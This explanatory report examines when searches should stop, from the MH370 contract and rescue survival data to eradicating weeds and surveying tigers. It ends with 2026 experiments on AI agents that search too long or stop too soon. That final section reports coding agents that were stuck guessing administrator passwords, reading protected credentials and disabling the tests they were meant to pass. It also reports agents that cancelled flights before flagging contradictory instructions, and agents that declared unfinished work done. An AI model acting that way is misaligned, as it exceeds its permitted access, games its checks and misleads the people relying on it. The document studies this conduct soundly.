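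Ocean Infinity then left with half the site unsearched. Its chief executive, Oliver Plunkett, said in the company's *Conclusion of the search for Malaysian Airlines flight MH370* (2026) that it hoped to return and could at least "say with confidence that it isn't where we looked". But Richard Godfrey, an engineer who studies the case independently, said in Edwards's *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes* (2026) that difficult terrain, limited sonar coverage and acoustic shadows could have hidden the wreck in places that ships had already surveyed.

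In June 2026 the Malaysian cabinet extended the MH370 search contract to 30 June 2027. The transport minister, Anthony Loke, said the extension would let the company use its main search equipment for other commercial contracts and then finish the remaining 7,428.54 square kilometres, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (2026). He expected the ships back between November and April, when the sea is calmer.

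The search resumed on 6 December 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the vessel Armada 86-05 will search intermittently for a total of 60 days in the area that technical assessments rate most likely to contain the plane. At the pace of the previous 28 days, the rest of the site would take about four weeks, so the plan leaves time for bad weather or searching difficult ground again.

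### Who decides under "no find, no fee"

A government that pays for each day of searching bears the cost c and receives the value R, so it has a reason to compare them. Under "no find, no fee", a failed look costs the government almost nothing. If a find is worth more to Malaysia than the $70 million fee, Malaysia has no financial reason to stop while a further look has any chance of success. In early 2026, Voice 370, a group that represents some of the families, argued that the government should grant any extension "without hesitation" because it would pay nothing unless the plane was found.

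The contractor now has to decide when to stop. It should continue while the chance of success times $70 million is greater than its costs, including what its ships could earn elsewhere. In practice, Ocean Infinity left in January 2026 with five months remaining on its contract with Malaysia, and its ships went to other paying work. The cabinet's extension in June was little evidence about the chance of finding the plane, because it would have made sense at almost any probability. The company's return is better evidence, since it is risking its own money. Even so, a company might accept a poor bet for the publicity a find would bring, and Plunkett has said that it also wants to give the families answers.

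The contractor may stop too soon, because the fee can be much smaller than the value of finding the plane. Suppose searching the rest of the site would cost Ocean Infinity $7 million, including lost earnings from other work. A company that cares only about money should continue if the chance of success is above 10%. If finding the plane is worth $280 million to everyone concerned, the search is worthwhile at any chance above 2.5%. Between those two figures, the company would stop even though continuing would be better overall. A higher fee would narrow the gap, but Malaysia would pay more if the search succeeded.

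A fee paid only for a find also affects how the contractor searches. The ATSB paid for sonar coverage, so it put its own representative on every ship and had independent experts check the data for anything the contractors had missed. A company paid only for a find has its own reason to look carefully. But it has little reason to go back over awkward gaps where the plane probably isn't, or to prove to others that a place is empty, because it isn't paid for that information, even though the next searcher would want it.

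Malaysia still controls the limits of the contract, which covers one site and ends on a fixed date. The government otherwise has little reason to stop, so these limits act as a stopping rule, but only if it does not extend them each time they are reached. It can also offer the same terms to other companies, as Voice 370 has asked. If several declined, that would be some evidence that people with money at stake thought success too unlikely to justify the cost.

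## Records of rescue searches and species surveys

Rescue teams look for lost people every day, and conservation managers regularly have to decide whether a weed or a rare animal is gone. These searches provide many more cases for testing a stopping rule than searches for airliners lost at sea, which are too rare to provide hundreds. The target can also change during the search, since a lost hiker may die, a surviving weed may spread, and a small population of tigers may die out.

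### When rescuers find survivors

In *Search Is a Time-Critical Event*, Adams, Schmidt and colleagues looked for a rule for ending a rescue search without abandoning anyone alive. Oregon Health & Science University, where Adams and Schmidt worked, reports that the team reviewed all 4,244 missions that began in Oregon from 1997 to 2003 and analysed those with a known outcome (OHSU, 2007). They built a model from 1,040 searches for 1,509 people and tested it on 1,262 later searches for 1,778 people.

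Time was the best predictor of survival. Rescuers found 99% of the survivors within 51 hours of the first report. The survival rate was high for people found within 17 hours, moderate between 17 and 51 hours, and low after that. People over 60 were less likely to survive, as were those who went missing on water rather than land. The data did not cover medical conditions or outdoor experience, and Adams warned against calling off every search after 51 hours.

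The 99% is the share of survivors who were found within 51 hours, not the chance that someone still missing after 51 hours is dead. Suppose rescuers find 990 people alive in the first 51 hours, then 10 alive and 40 dead after that. They found 99% of the survivors within 51 hours, but one in five of the people they found later was alive.

In the cases studied in *Persons with dementia missing in the community*, searchers found 90% of the survivors within two days, but only half of the 97 people who died. Those deaths were 30% of the sample, so roughly a third of the people found after two days were alive. The true share is probably higher, because the sample came from newspaper articles, which over-represent deaths. *Missing incidents and the risk of harm in persons living with dementia* reports only four deaths in 1,041 cases from Swedish police records.

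The 51-hour figure also depends on how fast rescuers work. The median police search in the Swedish records lasted 1.36 hours. If rescuers find most people that quickly, nearly all survivors will turn up early, even if a lost person could live for a week.

The records also lack survival times for people who were never found. The Oregon team analysed 2,302 of the 4,244 missions (54%). If search teams adopted a 51-hour limit, they would stop finding survivors after 51 hours, and their new records would seem to confirm the limit.

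When rescuers dig someone out of an avalanche after 20 minutes, they learn whether that person survived 20 minutes of burial, but not exactly how long the person could have survived. A statistical method for such *censored* data combines many of these cases to estimate how long buried people would live without rescue. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* describes its first use, on 422 people buried between 1981 and 1991. The estimated chance of survival was 92% at 15 minutes and 30% at 35 minutes. A rule for when to stop searching needs this kind of survival curve, but the method works only if searchers eventually find the people.

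### A target that may die

*Optimal Search for an Object with a Random Lifetime* (Nakai, 1982) models a search motivated by the problem of finding climbers lost on snowy mountains. The missing person is in one of several places, each with a different survival curve, and may die at any moment. The searcher can detect a body as easily as a living person, but earns a reward only if the person is alive. The model subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of time spent searching.

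In the first version of the model, the search continues until it finds the person, alive or dead, because the family wants the body back. The searcher should then give some priority to places where people die quickly. In one of Nakai's examples, the chance of success per unit of time is 0.30 in the first place, 0.27 in the second and 0.24 in the third. If the person could live forever, the searcher would start in the first place. But the average lifetime is 10 units of time in the first place, 3.3 in the second and 2 in the third, so the searcher should start in the third. After only about 0.08 units of time, the searcher should begin dividing the effort between the third place and the second.

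Nakai then lets the searcher stop. If there is only one place to search and the person is certainly there, the search should end when the product of the detection rate, the reward and the chance that the person is still alive falls to the cost per unit of time. Without the risk of death, the searcher would never have a reason to stop.

The same idea extends the stopping rule for a single place. If S_n is the chance that a person in the area is still alive after n failed looks, the searcher should continue while

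αp_nS_nR > c

The table applies this to the earlier example, with p = 0.9, α = 0.3, R = 100 and c = 2. It assumes the person is alive at the first look and has the same chance of surviving each interval between looks.

| Chance of surviving from one look to the next | Failures before stopping | Probability that the person is in the area, alive or dead, when the search ends | Failures before stopping if the person is certainly in the area |
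|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 6% | Never stop |
| 90% | 11 | 15% | 26 |
| 80% | 8 | 34% | 13 |
| 50% | 4 | 68% | 4 |

When people die quickly, a rescuer should stop searching while they still believe the person is probably in the area. The value of a life also has less effect on how long the search should last. If the chance of surviving each interval is 90%, raising R from 100 to 1,000 adds only five looks, compared with seven if the person were certain to survive.

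### How coast guards suspend a case

A coast guard planner has to estimate how long a missing person could live and how thoroughly the search has covered the places where they might be. The survival estimate depends mainly on the water temperature, the person's clothing and whether they have a life jacket or raft. To estimate coverage, the U.S. Coast Guard uses software that simulates the drift of up to 10,000 particles for each account of what happened. The software allows for wind and current every 20 minutes, and factors in earlier failed searches when it recommends the next one.

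The decision to suspend a search depends on both how well the area has been covered and how likely the person is to be alive. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a person is in the search area, and each flight over it has a 60% chance of detecting them if they are there. After three failed flights, the chance that they are there is 37%. If they are in a raft in warm water and have an 80% chance of being alive, the next flight has about an 18% chance of finding them alive. If they are in cold water and have a 5% chance of being alive, that falls to about 1%. Coverage is the same in both cases, but only the cold-water search is close to suspension.

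The average survival time is a poor limit for a rescue search, because many people outlive it. Planners need to know how long the hardiest person in the missing person's situation might survive.

Mountain rescuers use similar criteria to decide when to stop searching. Brookman and Deduck, of an Idaho mountain rescue unit, list the chance of finding a living person and whether the team has searched every reasonable scenario well enough. They also list the weather, the risk to searchers and whether any clues remain to follow up.

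### When to declare a weed gone

Bitterweed, *Helenium amarum*, is a North American plant that infested more than 50 hectares of south-eastern Queensland and took 39 years to eradicate. When a year passes in which nobody finds a plant, managers of such a programme have to decide how many more years to look.

Programs to eradicate invasive species often stop searching after a fixed period without a detection. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report in *Invasive species eradication* that this period is usually two years for animals and three to five for weeds. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) replaced such rules with a comparison of costs. Another year of surveys costs money, but stopping while some plants survive risks an escape and a new outbreak. They chose the number of surveys without a find that minimizes the expected total cost of surveying and of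 a possible escape.

Rout, Salomon and McCarthy (2009) explain in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* that the calculation needs the chance that a survey detects the weed if it is there and the chance that the weed persists. In a simplified example, suppose there is a 50% chance that some plants survived the control programme. Surviving plants have a 90% chance of persisting from one year to the next, and a survey has an 80% chance of detecting them. Each year, the chance that the weed is still there and undetected falls to 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, of its previous value. A survey costs $10,000 and an escape would cost $10 million. The table leaves out the cost of killing any plants that the surveys find.

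| Clean surveys before stopping | Cost of surveys | Expected cost of an escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $900,000 | $910,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $162,000 | $182,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $29,200 | $59,200 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $5,200 | $45,200 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $900 | $50,900 |
| 6 | $60,000 | $200 | $60,200 |

The managers should stop after four surveys without finding the weed. If they stopped as soon as they were 95% sure it was gone, they would stop after two, and the expected cost would be four times as high. Because the answer depends on the weed, Regan and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that comes close to the exact solution, rather than one number of years for every programme. When they applied their method to bitterweed, they found that the managers had been cautious about stopping.

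Dormant seeds complicate this calculation. All six surveys will miss a seed that lies dormant for six years, so the misses share a cause, as they do with a blind sensor. Ramsey and colleagues also object that the method treats its estimates of detection and persistence as exact, and that managers can rarely put a price on lost biodiversity or a damaged reputation. Rout and colleagues use the record of past sightings instead of estimating the two probabilities.

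Many managers set a target for the probability that the species is absent. How much surveying this requires depends heavily on the prior, which is how sure the manager was before surveying. Ramsey and colleagues calculate that a manager who starts 90% sure of success needs only a 53% chance of detecting any survivors to become 95% sure, but a 91% chance to become 99% sure. Past programmes can supply a prior, which is rarely possible for a wreck. A database of more than 1,550 eradication attempts on islands records 1,081 successes, or about 70%. A manager who starts from that figure needs an 88% chance of detecting survivors to become 95% sure.

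Such targets can mislead when a programme clears a large region one zone at a time. If ten zones each have a 95% chance of being clear, the chance that all ten are clear is only 60%. Ramsey and colleagues therefore recommend continuing cheap surveillance, such as collecting reports from the public, after the main team moves on. Any survivors should multiply and become easier to detect.

### When to give up on a rare animal

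Managers can protect a threatened species without knowing whether it is still there. *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues, 2008) is about managers who choose each year whether to protect a site, survey it or spend the money elsewhere. Its main example is the Sumatran tiger, which rangers seldom see.

The model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which a decision-maker cannot see the true state of the world and acts on its probability instead. The population is either present or extinct, and once extinct it never returns. After each year, Bayes' rule updates the probability that it is present. Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021), in *A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, restate the tiger example with these numbers:

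| Action | Chance of extinction in a year | Chance of seeing tigers if they are present | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 5.8% | 1% | 18.8 |
| Survey | 10% | 78% | 10.8 |
| Do nothing | 10% | 1% | 0 |

A living population is worth 175 a year in the same units as the costs, and each year counts for 5% less than the one before.

The best policy is to protect the site, then survey it, then give up. With these numbers, protection should last ten years after the last sighting. By then the chance that tigers remain has fallen to 53%, and it is worth leaving any that remain unprotected for a year to survey for them. A survey that finds none lowers the chance to 17%, and a second lowers it to 4%, at which point managers should give up.

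In this model, ten years without a sighting is very weak evidence that the tigers are gone, because rangers rarely see them even when they are present. Even without any searching, the chance that a protected population had survived would have fallen to 55%. Almost all of the decline comes from the assumed risk of extinction, so the timing depends on how well managers know that risk.

When the 2008 study came out, Chadès told the University of Queensland (2008) that, as a rough guide, managers who cannot find a species after seven or more years should probably give up on the site. The right number of years also depends on how valuable the species is, how easy it is to find and how likely it is to die out. McDonald-Madden said that managers should often protect an unseen species for longer than the researchers had expected.

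In the simplified tiger model, managers cannot protect and survey in the same year, but in practice they can split a budget between the two. McDonald-Madden, Chades and colleagues, in *Should I Spread My Risk or Concentrate My Efforts*, report that managers in the Kerinci Seblat region of Sumatra spent about $30,000 a year on tigers, a third of it on surveys. If managers can survey while keeping most of the protection in place, they have less reason to wait ten years before the first survey.

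### Which mistake costs more

If rescuers stop searching too soon, someone can die, but continuing too long wastes money, puts searchers at risk and keeps them from other calls. *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior* puts the cost of searching for 46,609 people lost in U.S. national parks between 2004 and 2014 at $51.4 million, about $1,100 each. An hour of helicopter time cost the U.S. Coast Guard up to $14,000 at 2008 rates. If saving a life is worth $10 million, an hour at that rate is justified when its chance of success is above about 1 in 700. Stopping too soon is therefore the worse mistake as long as survival is plausible. Once it isn't, searchers can recover only a body, which may not justify the risk to them.

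Stopping a search for an invasive weed too early also usually costs more than stopping too late. In the example above, stopping two years early raises the expected cost by about $137,000, while stopping two years late raises it by $15,000. The difference would shrink if an escape were cheap to contain or if surviving plants were easy to spot later.

For the tigers, the losses from stopping too early and too late are closer in size. Ending protection five years early lowers the plan's expected value by 1.2%, and ending it five years late lowers it by 0.6%. Never surveying or giving up lowers it by about 8%, because managers may spend decades protecting a forest with no tigers when the money could have helped another population.

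People are more likely to hear about searches that stopped too soon than about those that went on too long. A species presumed extinct makes news when it reappears, while managers who protect an empty site may never learn of their mistake. Chadès told the University of Queensland that many species assumed extinct have reappeared, but that managers are still protecting at least as many that have probably gone.

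## Experiments on whether AI agents stop

In experiments published in 2026, some AI agents kept searching long after they had judged that the search was making no progress. Others stopped with much of the work undone.

### A search tool that fails on purpose

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each question came with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent could search the collection, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish by answering. If it did not answer within eight actions, the question counted as wrong.

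The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its result with a paragraph from another question's collection, so the agent still received readable text, but on the wrong subject. They ran every question under six conditions: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, or worked twice and then failed for good. An agent that gave up on the tool at the first useless result would miss questions it could have answered after the tool recovered, while an agent that never gave up would use all its actions on a tool that no longer worked.

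Bayes' rule shows how long to wait for a failed tool to recover. Suppose the six conditions are equally likely and the agent can tell when the tool has failed. If the first result is a failure, four conditions are still possible, and the chance that the tool will never recover is 25%. It rises to 33% after two failures and 50% after three. After four it is 100%, because no tool in the main experiment recovered later than that. The agents did not know when tools could recover, but by the researchers' threshold of five useless results in a row, an agent had very little to gain from another search.

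At each step, Zhang and colleagues recorded the agent's *judgment*, *beliefs* and *action* separately. For the judgment, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless. They kept the reply out of the original conversation so that it could not influence the agent. In another copy, they asked for the agent's beliefs, meaning its estimated chances of being right if it kept searching and if it answered at once. The action was whatever the agent did next in the original conversation.

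### Judgments that did not lead to action

The researchers tested seven agents. Four used the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to search. Six of the agents each called the results of a failing tool useless 97–100% of the time. This leaves out Claude Sonnet 5, because the researchers did not save most of its judgments.

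Yet after calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of 284. In one run, it dismissed every result as irrelevant, recalled at the sixth step that the person in question was in a band, and kept searching until it had no actions left. The two exceptions were Search-R1, which answered 18% of such questions, and Claude Sonnet 5, which used up its budget on 45%.

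Answering after several useless results would have helped. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions, or 40%. The three smallest open models were right 15–17% of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7% if they continued.

Mistaken optimism about the next search is unlikely to explain why every agent kept searching. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering at once. Even when their own estimates favoured answering, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 11% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 5%. These estimates are self-reported and may not reflect whatever determines the models' actions.

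To find out what makes an agent stop, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one run it judged all five useless, and in another it judged the second useful and the last three useless. An agent that counts useless results should stop more often in cases like the first. An agent that always stops after the sixth action, or just before a deadline, should stop equally often in both. Δ, the first stopping rate minus the second, is therefore positive for an agent that responds to a streak of failures and zero for one that responds only to the step number or the deadline.

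Comparing different steps would be misleading. If a tool fails from the start, failures accumulate with every step, so an agent that merely stops late seems to be responding to the failures. In a simulation, an agent that always stopped at the sixth action scored +0.50 on a measure that compares different steps and zero on Δ.

Δ was negative for all four open models, from −2 to −11 percentage points. This may be partly because an agent with one useful result has something to base an answer on. But when the researchers controlled for this, each further useless result still made the three smallest models one or two percentage points less likely to answer.

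### Permission, budgets, rules and prices

The basic prompt left out the limit of eight actions and the penalty for not answering. An agent that assumed it could keep looking indefinitely without penalty would have had no reason to stop, so Zhang and colleagues varied what they told the agents. The table gives the average success over the six conditions, with Δ in percentage points in brackets.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
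|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% (−11) | 26% (−2) | 45% (−6) | 51% (−7) |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21% (−16) | 27% (−19) | 42% (−32) | 52% (+1) |
| Permission and a stated budget | 33% (−18) | 31% (−10) | 46% (−20) | 58% (0) |
| Permission and a stated rule | 21% (−31) | 27% (+9) | 44% (−18) | 53% (+8) |
| Permission, a stated budget and a price | 33% (−18) | 32% (−17) | 46% (−19) | 58% (+9) |
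| Enforced rule | 24% (+33) | 33% (+37) | 47% (+33) | 57% (+33) |
| Enforced rule, permission and a stated budget | 38% (+21) | 34% (+27) | 48% (+20) | 58% (+19) |

Permission to answer from memory hardly changed the success of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but at the wrong times. On 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result.

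A *stated budget*, with a counter of remaining actions, raised success for every open model. But on a dead tool, the three smallest of these models waited until their final action to give 51–79% of their answers.

The *stated rule* was that the agent should stop consulting the collection after five useless results in a row and answer from its own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it only in part. Haiku answered on 57% of questions when the tool was dead. The other two open models tended to answer early regardless of how they had judged the results.

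Under the *stated price*, an agent lost 0.05 points for each search and earned 1 point for a correct answer, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. The three smallest models still answered at the deadline. This is stronger evidence of poor stopping than their behaviour under the stated budget, where an agent lost no points by using all its searches.

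Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted quite differently to the price. When the tool was dead, it answered 98.5% of questions. Its average success on the same 200 questions was 52% unaided, 61% under the enforced rule and 66% with the price. It was about equally likely to stop at a given step whatever the tool had returned, so the price led it to finish without making it respond to the evidence. Changes the researchers made to prevent formatting errors may account for a few percentage points of the gain.

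Under the *enforced rule*, the harness counted useless judgments and, after five in a row, removed the search tools so that the agent could only answer. The positive Δ in the table is expected, because the harness stopped the search. The more informative result is that success rose for all four open models and by ten points for Claude Haiku 4.5, with little loss on questions where the tool recovered. For Claude Sonnet 5, success with a dead tool rose from 40% to 51%, but the gain over all six conditions was only two points, which could be chance with 100 questions.

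The researchers showed the three smallest models a running count of their useless results and asked them to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed between −14 and −24 points, so losing count was not the main problem either.

A crude detector, which marked a result as useless if it shared few words with the question, worked about as well in the harness as the agents' own judgments. Asking an agent to judge every result takes three to five extra calls per question. A keyword search of the reasoning the agent already writes could replace these calls for three of the four open models, but it failed for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes an assessment of a result.

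### What happened when the budget doubled

With 8 actions, a stated budget gave about the same success as the enforced rule for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, and greater success for Qwen2.5-7B. To distinguish the effects of the budget and the rule, Zhang and colleagues allowed 16 actions. The table shows results for questions where the tool never worked, with the 8-action figure before the 16-action figure.

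| Model | Typical answering step, stated budget | Searches per question, stated budget | Success, stated budget | Searches per question, enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8, then 16 | 6.8, then 13.4 | 9.0%, then 9.3% | 2.8, then 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8, then 16 | 7.0, then 14.4 | 5.7%, then 5.0% | 5.1, then 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8, then 16 | 5.8, then 12.0 | 20.3%, then 18.3% | 5.1, then 5.5 |
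| Qwen3-32B | 6, then 7 | 4.6, then 6.7 | 33.0%, then 34.7% | 5.0, then 5.0 |

The three smallest models roughly doubled their searches and gained nothing. A budget therefore ends a search, but these agents also use it to decide how long to search. Someone who doubles the budget to be safe should expect the agents to use nearly all of the extra searches whenever the tool is broken. With the enforced rule, a generous budget leads to far fewer wasted searches, because an agent reaches the limit only if its results are worth having.

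### Where the result holds

The researchers wrote down 19 predictions before repeating the main tests on 300 new questions, and all 19 held. The pattern also appeared when the three smallest models judged whether 292 claims were true or false. Enforcing the rule gained 13 to 20 points on this task, more than in the earlier tests, because even a guess is right half the time.

Paragraphs on the wrong subject are easy to recognise, so in harder versions the tool returned paragraphs on the right subject that did not contain the answer. The open models called 76–97% of results useless, depending on the model and the version. After five such judgments, they gave an answer on 2–23% of questions. The gap between judging results useless and acting on that judgment persisted, though it narrowed for some models.

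Letting a model reason at length before each action did not solve the problem. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode answered from memory on 97% of questions with a dead tool, up from 11%. It also gave up too early on tools that were about to recover: when a tool came back after two failures, the model had already answered on 47% of questions.

In another version, the agents had a second search tool that always worked but that the prompt described as slower and more expensive. This tested whether agents would try a different tool when they had reason to stop repeating the same kind of search. When the first tool did not work, Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%, and its success rate fell to 5%, from 50% when the first tool worked.

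The effect of the enforced rule depends on its threshold. When Zhang and colleagues let the tool recover after five failures, just as the harness cut it off, the rule reduced Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. Choosing a threshold for a real tool would require knowing how long its failures usually last.

An artificial task lets researchers change one thing at a time and know whether another search could have helped. Using one, Zhang and colleagues showed that recognising useless results was not enough to make these agents stop. Their results do not establish how often agents in real use get stuck, or how an agent with hundreds of steps and real money to spend would behave. Real tools also fail in messier ways, such as by returning old or incomplete information.

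Every question also had an answer, often one the model could remember. An agent that stopped searching had to guess from memory, which would be useless for something like a customer's order number. The scoring gave no credit for reporting that the fact could not be found. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent leaves a bad source, which is easier to reward than concluding that the target is absent.

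The researchers used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol only to label transcripts, and did not test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra or any Gemini model. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than the others without help, so the figures for the smaller models should not be read as estimates for newer ones.

### Coding tasks that an agent cannot finish alone

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication with longer tasks. It tested coding agents on 102 bug-fixing tasks that an agent could normally solve, with one of twelve obstacles added. Six of the obstacles, such as read-only source files, blocked the work until someone outside intervened. Two others went away if the agent tried again, so giving up at the first error was also a mistake. Each agent had 80 steps.

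For each obstacle, the researchers specified what an agent would have to see to know that it needed help. With read-only files, for example, the agent had to try to make a change and be refused, then either check who owned the files or fail to change their permissions. Across eight model configurations, including ones with Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs where they needed help. They had it after seven or eight steps on average, but a third of the runs still continued until all 80 steps were used.

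Some agents used the remaining steps to guess administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disable the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. The researchers judged this by what was on the agent's screen, so we can't infer whether the agent had concluded that it was stuck. Zhang and colleagues have the agents' own judgments, but on a much smaller task. Together, the two studies make a stronger case than either does alone.

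*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that in simple grid worlds, some failures come from how agents turn information into action, not from a lack of information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found some evidence that in artificial search tasks, past work on a dead end can keep agents there, beyond the effect of having more text to read.

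### Agents that stop too soon

Other experiments found the opposite fault. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every relevant document in a collection, such as every medical paper reporting a certain drug reaction. The collections held about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, of which around one in twenty was relevant. The agents were GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

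The GPT agents found 63% and 70% of the relevant documents on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 82%. All three could recognise relevant documents in samples of 100, scoring 93–94% on a measure that counts both misses and false finds. But the GPT agents mostly searched for word patterns and rarely warned that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. Claude Opus 5.5 divided the reading among other agents and processed more than two and a half times the amount of text in the collection.

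A simple program that passed every document to a much weaker model, GPT-6-Luna, found 81% and processed less text than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Here too, the harness did well because it controlled when the search stopped, in this case by preventing it from ending early.

Stopping too soon was also the main fault in *BABA-Bench* (2026), in which agents handle long cases for patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open, and 21% because it reached the limit on actions. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) tested two small vision models on hard searches of images and found that giving up or answering too early accounted for 75% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and 85% of Gemma4-E4B's.

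*Done, But Still Working* (2026) describes coding agents that keep working after their repair is correct. With perfect hindsight, stopping when the agent's own tests passed could have saved 57% of the cost for Qwen3.6-27B in one harness but only 25% in another. Without hindsight, a rule that stopped agents at the first passed test saved 24–31%, but they solved up to 3.9 percentage points fewer tasks. Perhaps agents stop once they have something to hand in, complete or not, and carry on when they have nothing. That would explain the partial lists of documents and the endless searches with a broken tool, but not the coding agents that continue after a correct repair. No single correction, such as telling every agent to stop earlier, would help in all these cases.

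### Knowing when not to act

An agent looking for a way to complete a task may have to conclude that it should not complete it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The second task in each pair is the same as the first except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes the second task only if it refuses or asks for clarification, and does not take the action.

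Seventeen models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The tasks came in pairs, one of each kind, so an agent could not score well by always acting or always refusing. An agent that chose at random would get both tasks in a pair right at most 25% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%.

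Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should do and 65.4% of those it should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0% respectively, and was the only model that did better on the tasks it should decline. How well a model did on one kind of task did not predict how well it did on the other. Within a pair of tasks, each model was slightly less likely to pass one if it passed the other.

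In some tasks, the problem appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped it. Seven models cancelled a flight before reporting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping late is worse here than in a document search, where an extra search costs a little money but changes nothing.

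A language model generated all the tasks and simulated services, but three people who checked 100 of the pairs rated 94–98% of them as well designed. Each model attempted each task once. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results do not cover the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5. Only some of the tasks involve a failed search, so the 59.1% figure does not measure how often agents give up on a failed search.

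### Training agents to recognise when they know enough

Training may discourage an agent from giving up. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and no answer earn zero, guessing is never worse than not answering. *EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search with that kind of scoring, then gave it questions with the evidence deleted. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 steps, that fell to between 3% and 14%. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would raise the agent's expected score only if it was more than 50% sure.

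Training can also teach models to judge better when to stop. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) started with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. They looked for points where one more question and answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled them as places to stop. They then replaced that last question and answer with a less helpful one, so that the chance fell below 30%, and labelled the new version as a place to continue. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the pairs and the reasons.

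Because the two conversations in a pair are equally long and almost identical, the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. When trained on ordinary examples, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. After training on pairs, it was most likely to stop just after the decisive answer.

The trained model reached more correct diagnoses than a rule that always stopped after the same average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in its training data. The same method helped Qwen3-1.7B decide when to stop thinking about competition mathematics problems. The models are very small by 2026 standards, and the patients were simulated. A newer method, *JET* (2026), uses a similar idea for agents that answer questions about software. It makes the agent answer after every step, finds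 the earliest step where its answers are best, and trains it to stop there.

CaRT trains an agent to stop when it has found what it needs, but not when the information will never come. In one version, the researchers rewarded the model for stopping if the chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 50%, and for continuing if it was lower. If a patient's answers never raised the chance to 50%, this reward would favor asking questions forever. Training an agent to abandon hopeless searches would require examples in which stopping is right even though the agent still doesn't know the answer.

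### Permission to quit

Changing an agent's prompt takes less work than training it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated situations where vague instructions could lead an agent to do harm, such as sending money to the wrong account. One prompt did not mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and a third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

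Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Allowing the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling it when it must quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

| Model | Share of tasks quit under the third prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
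| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | +0.36 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.06 |
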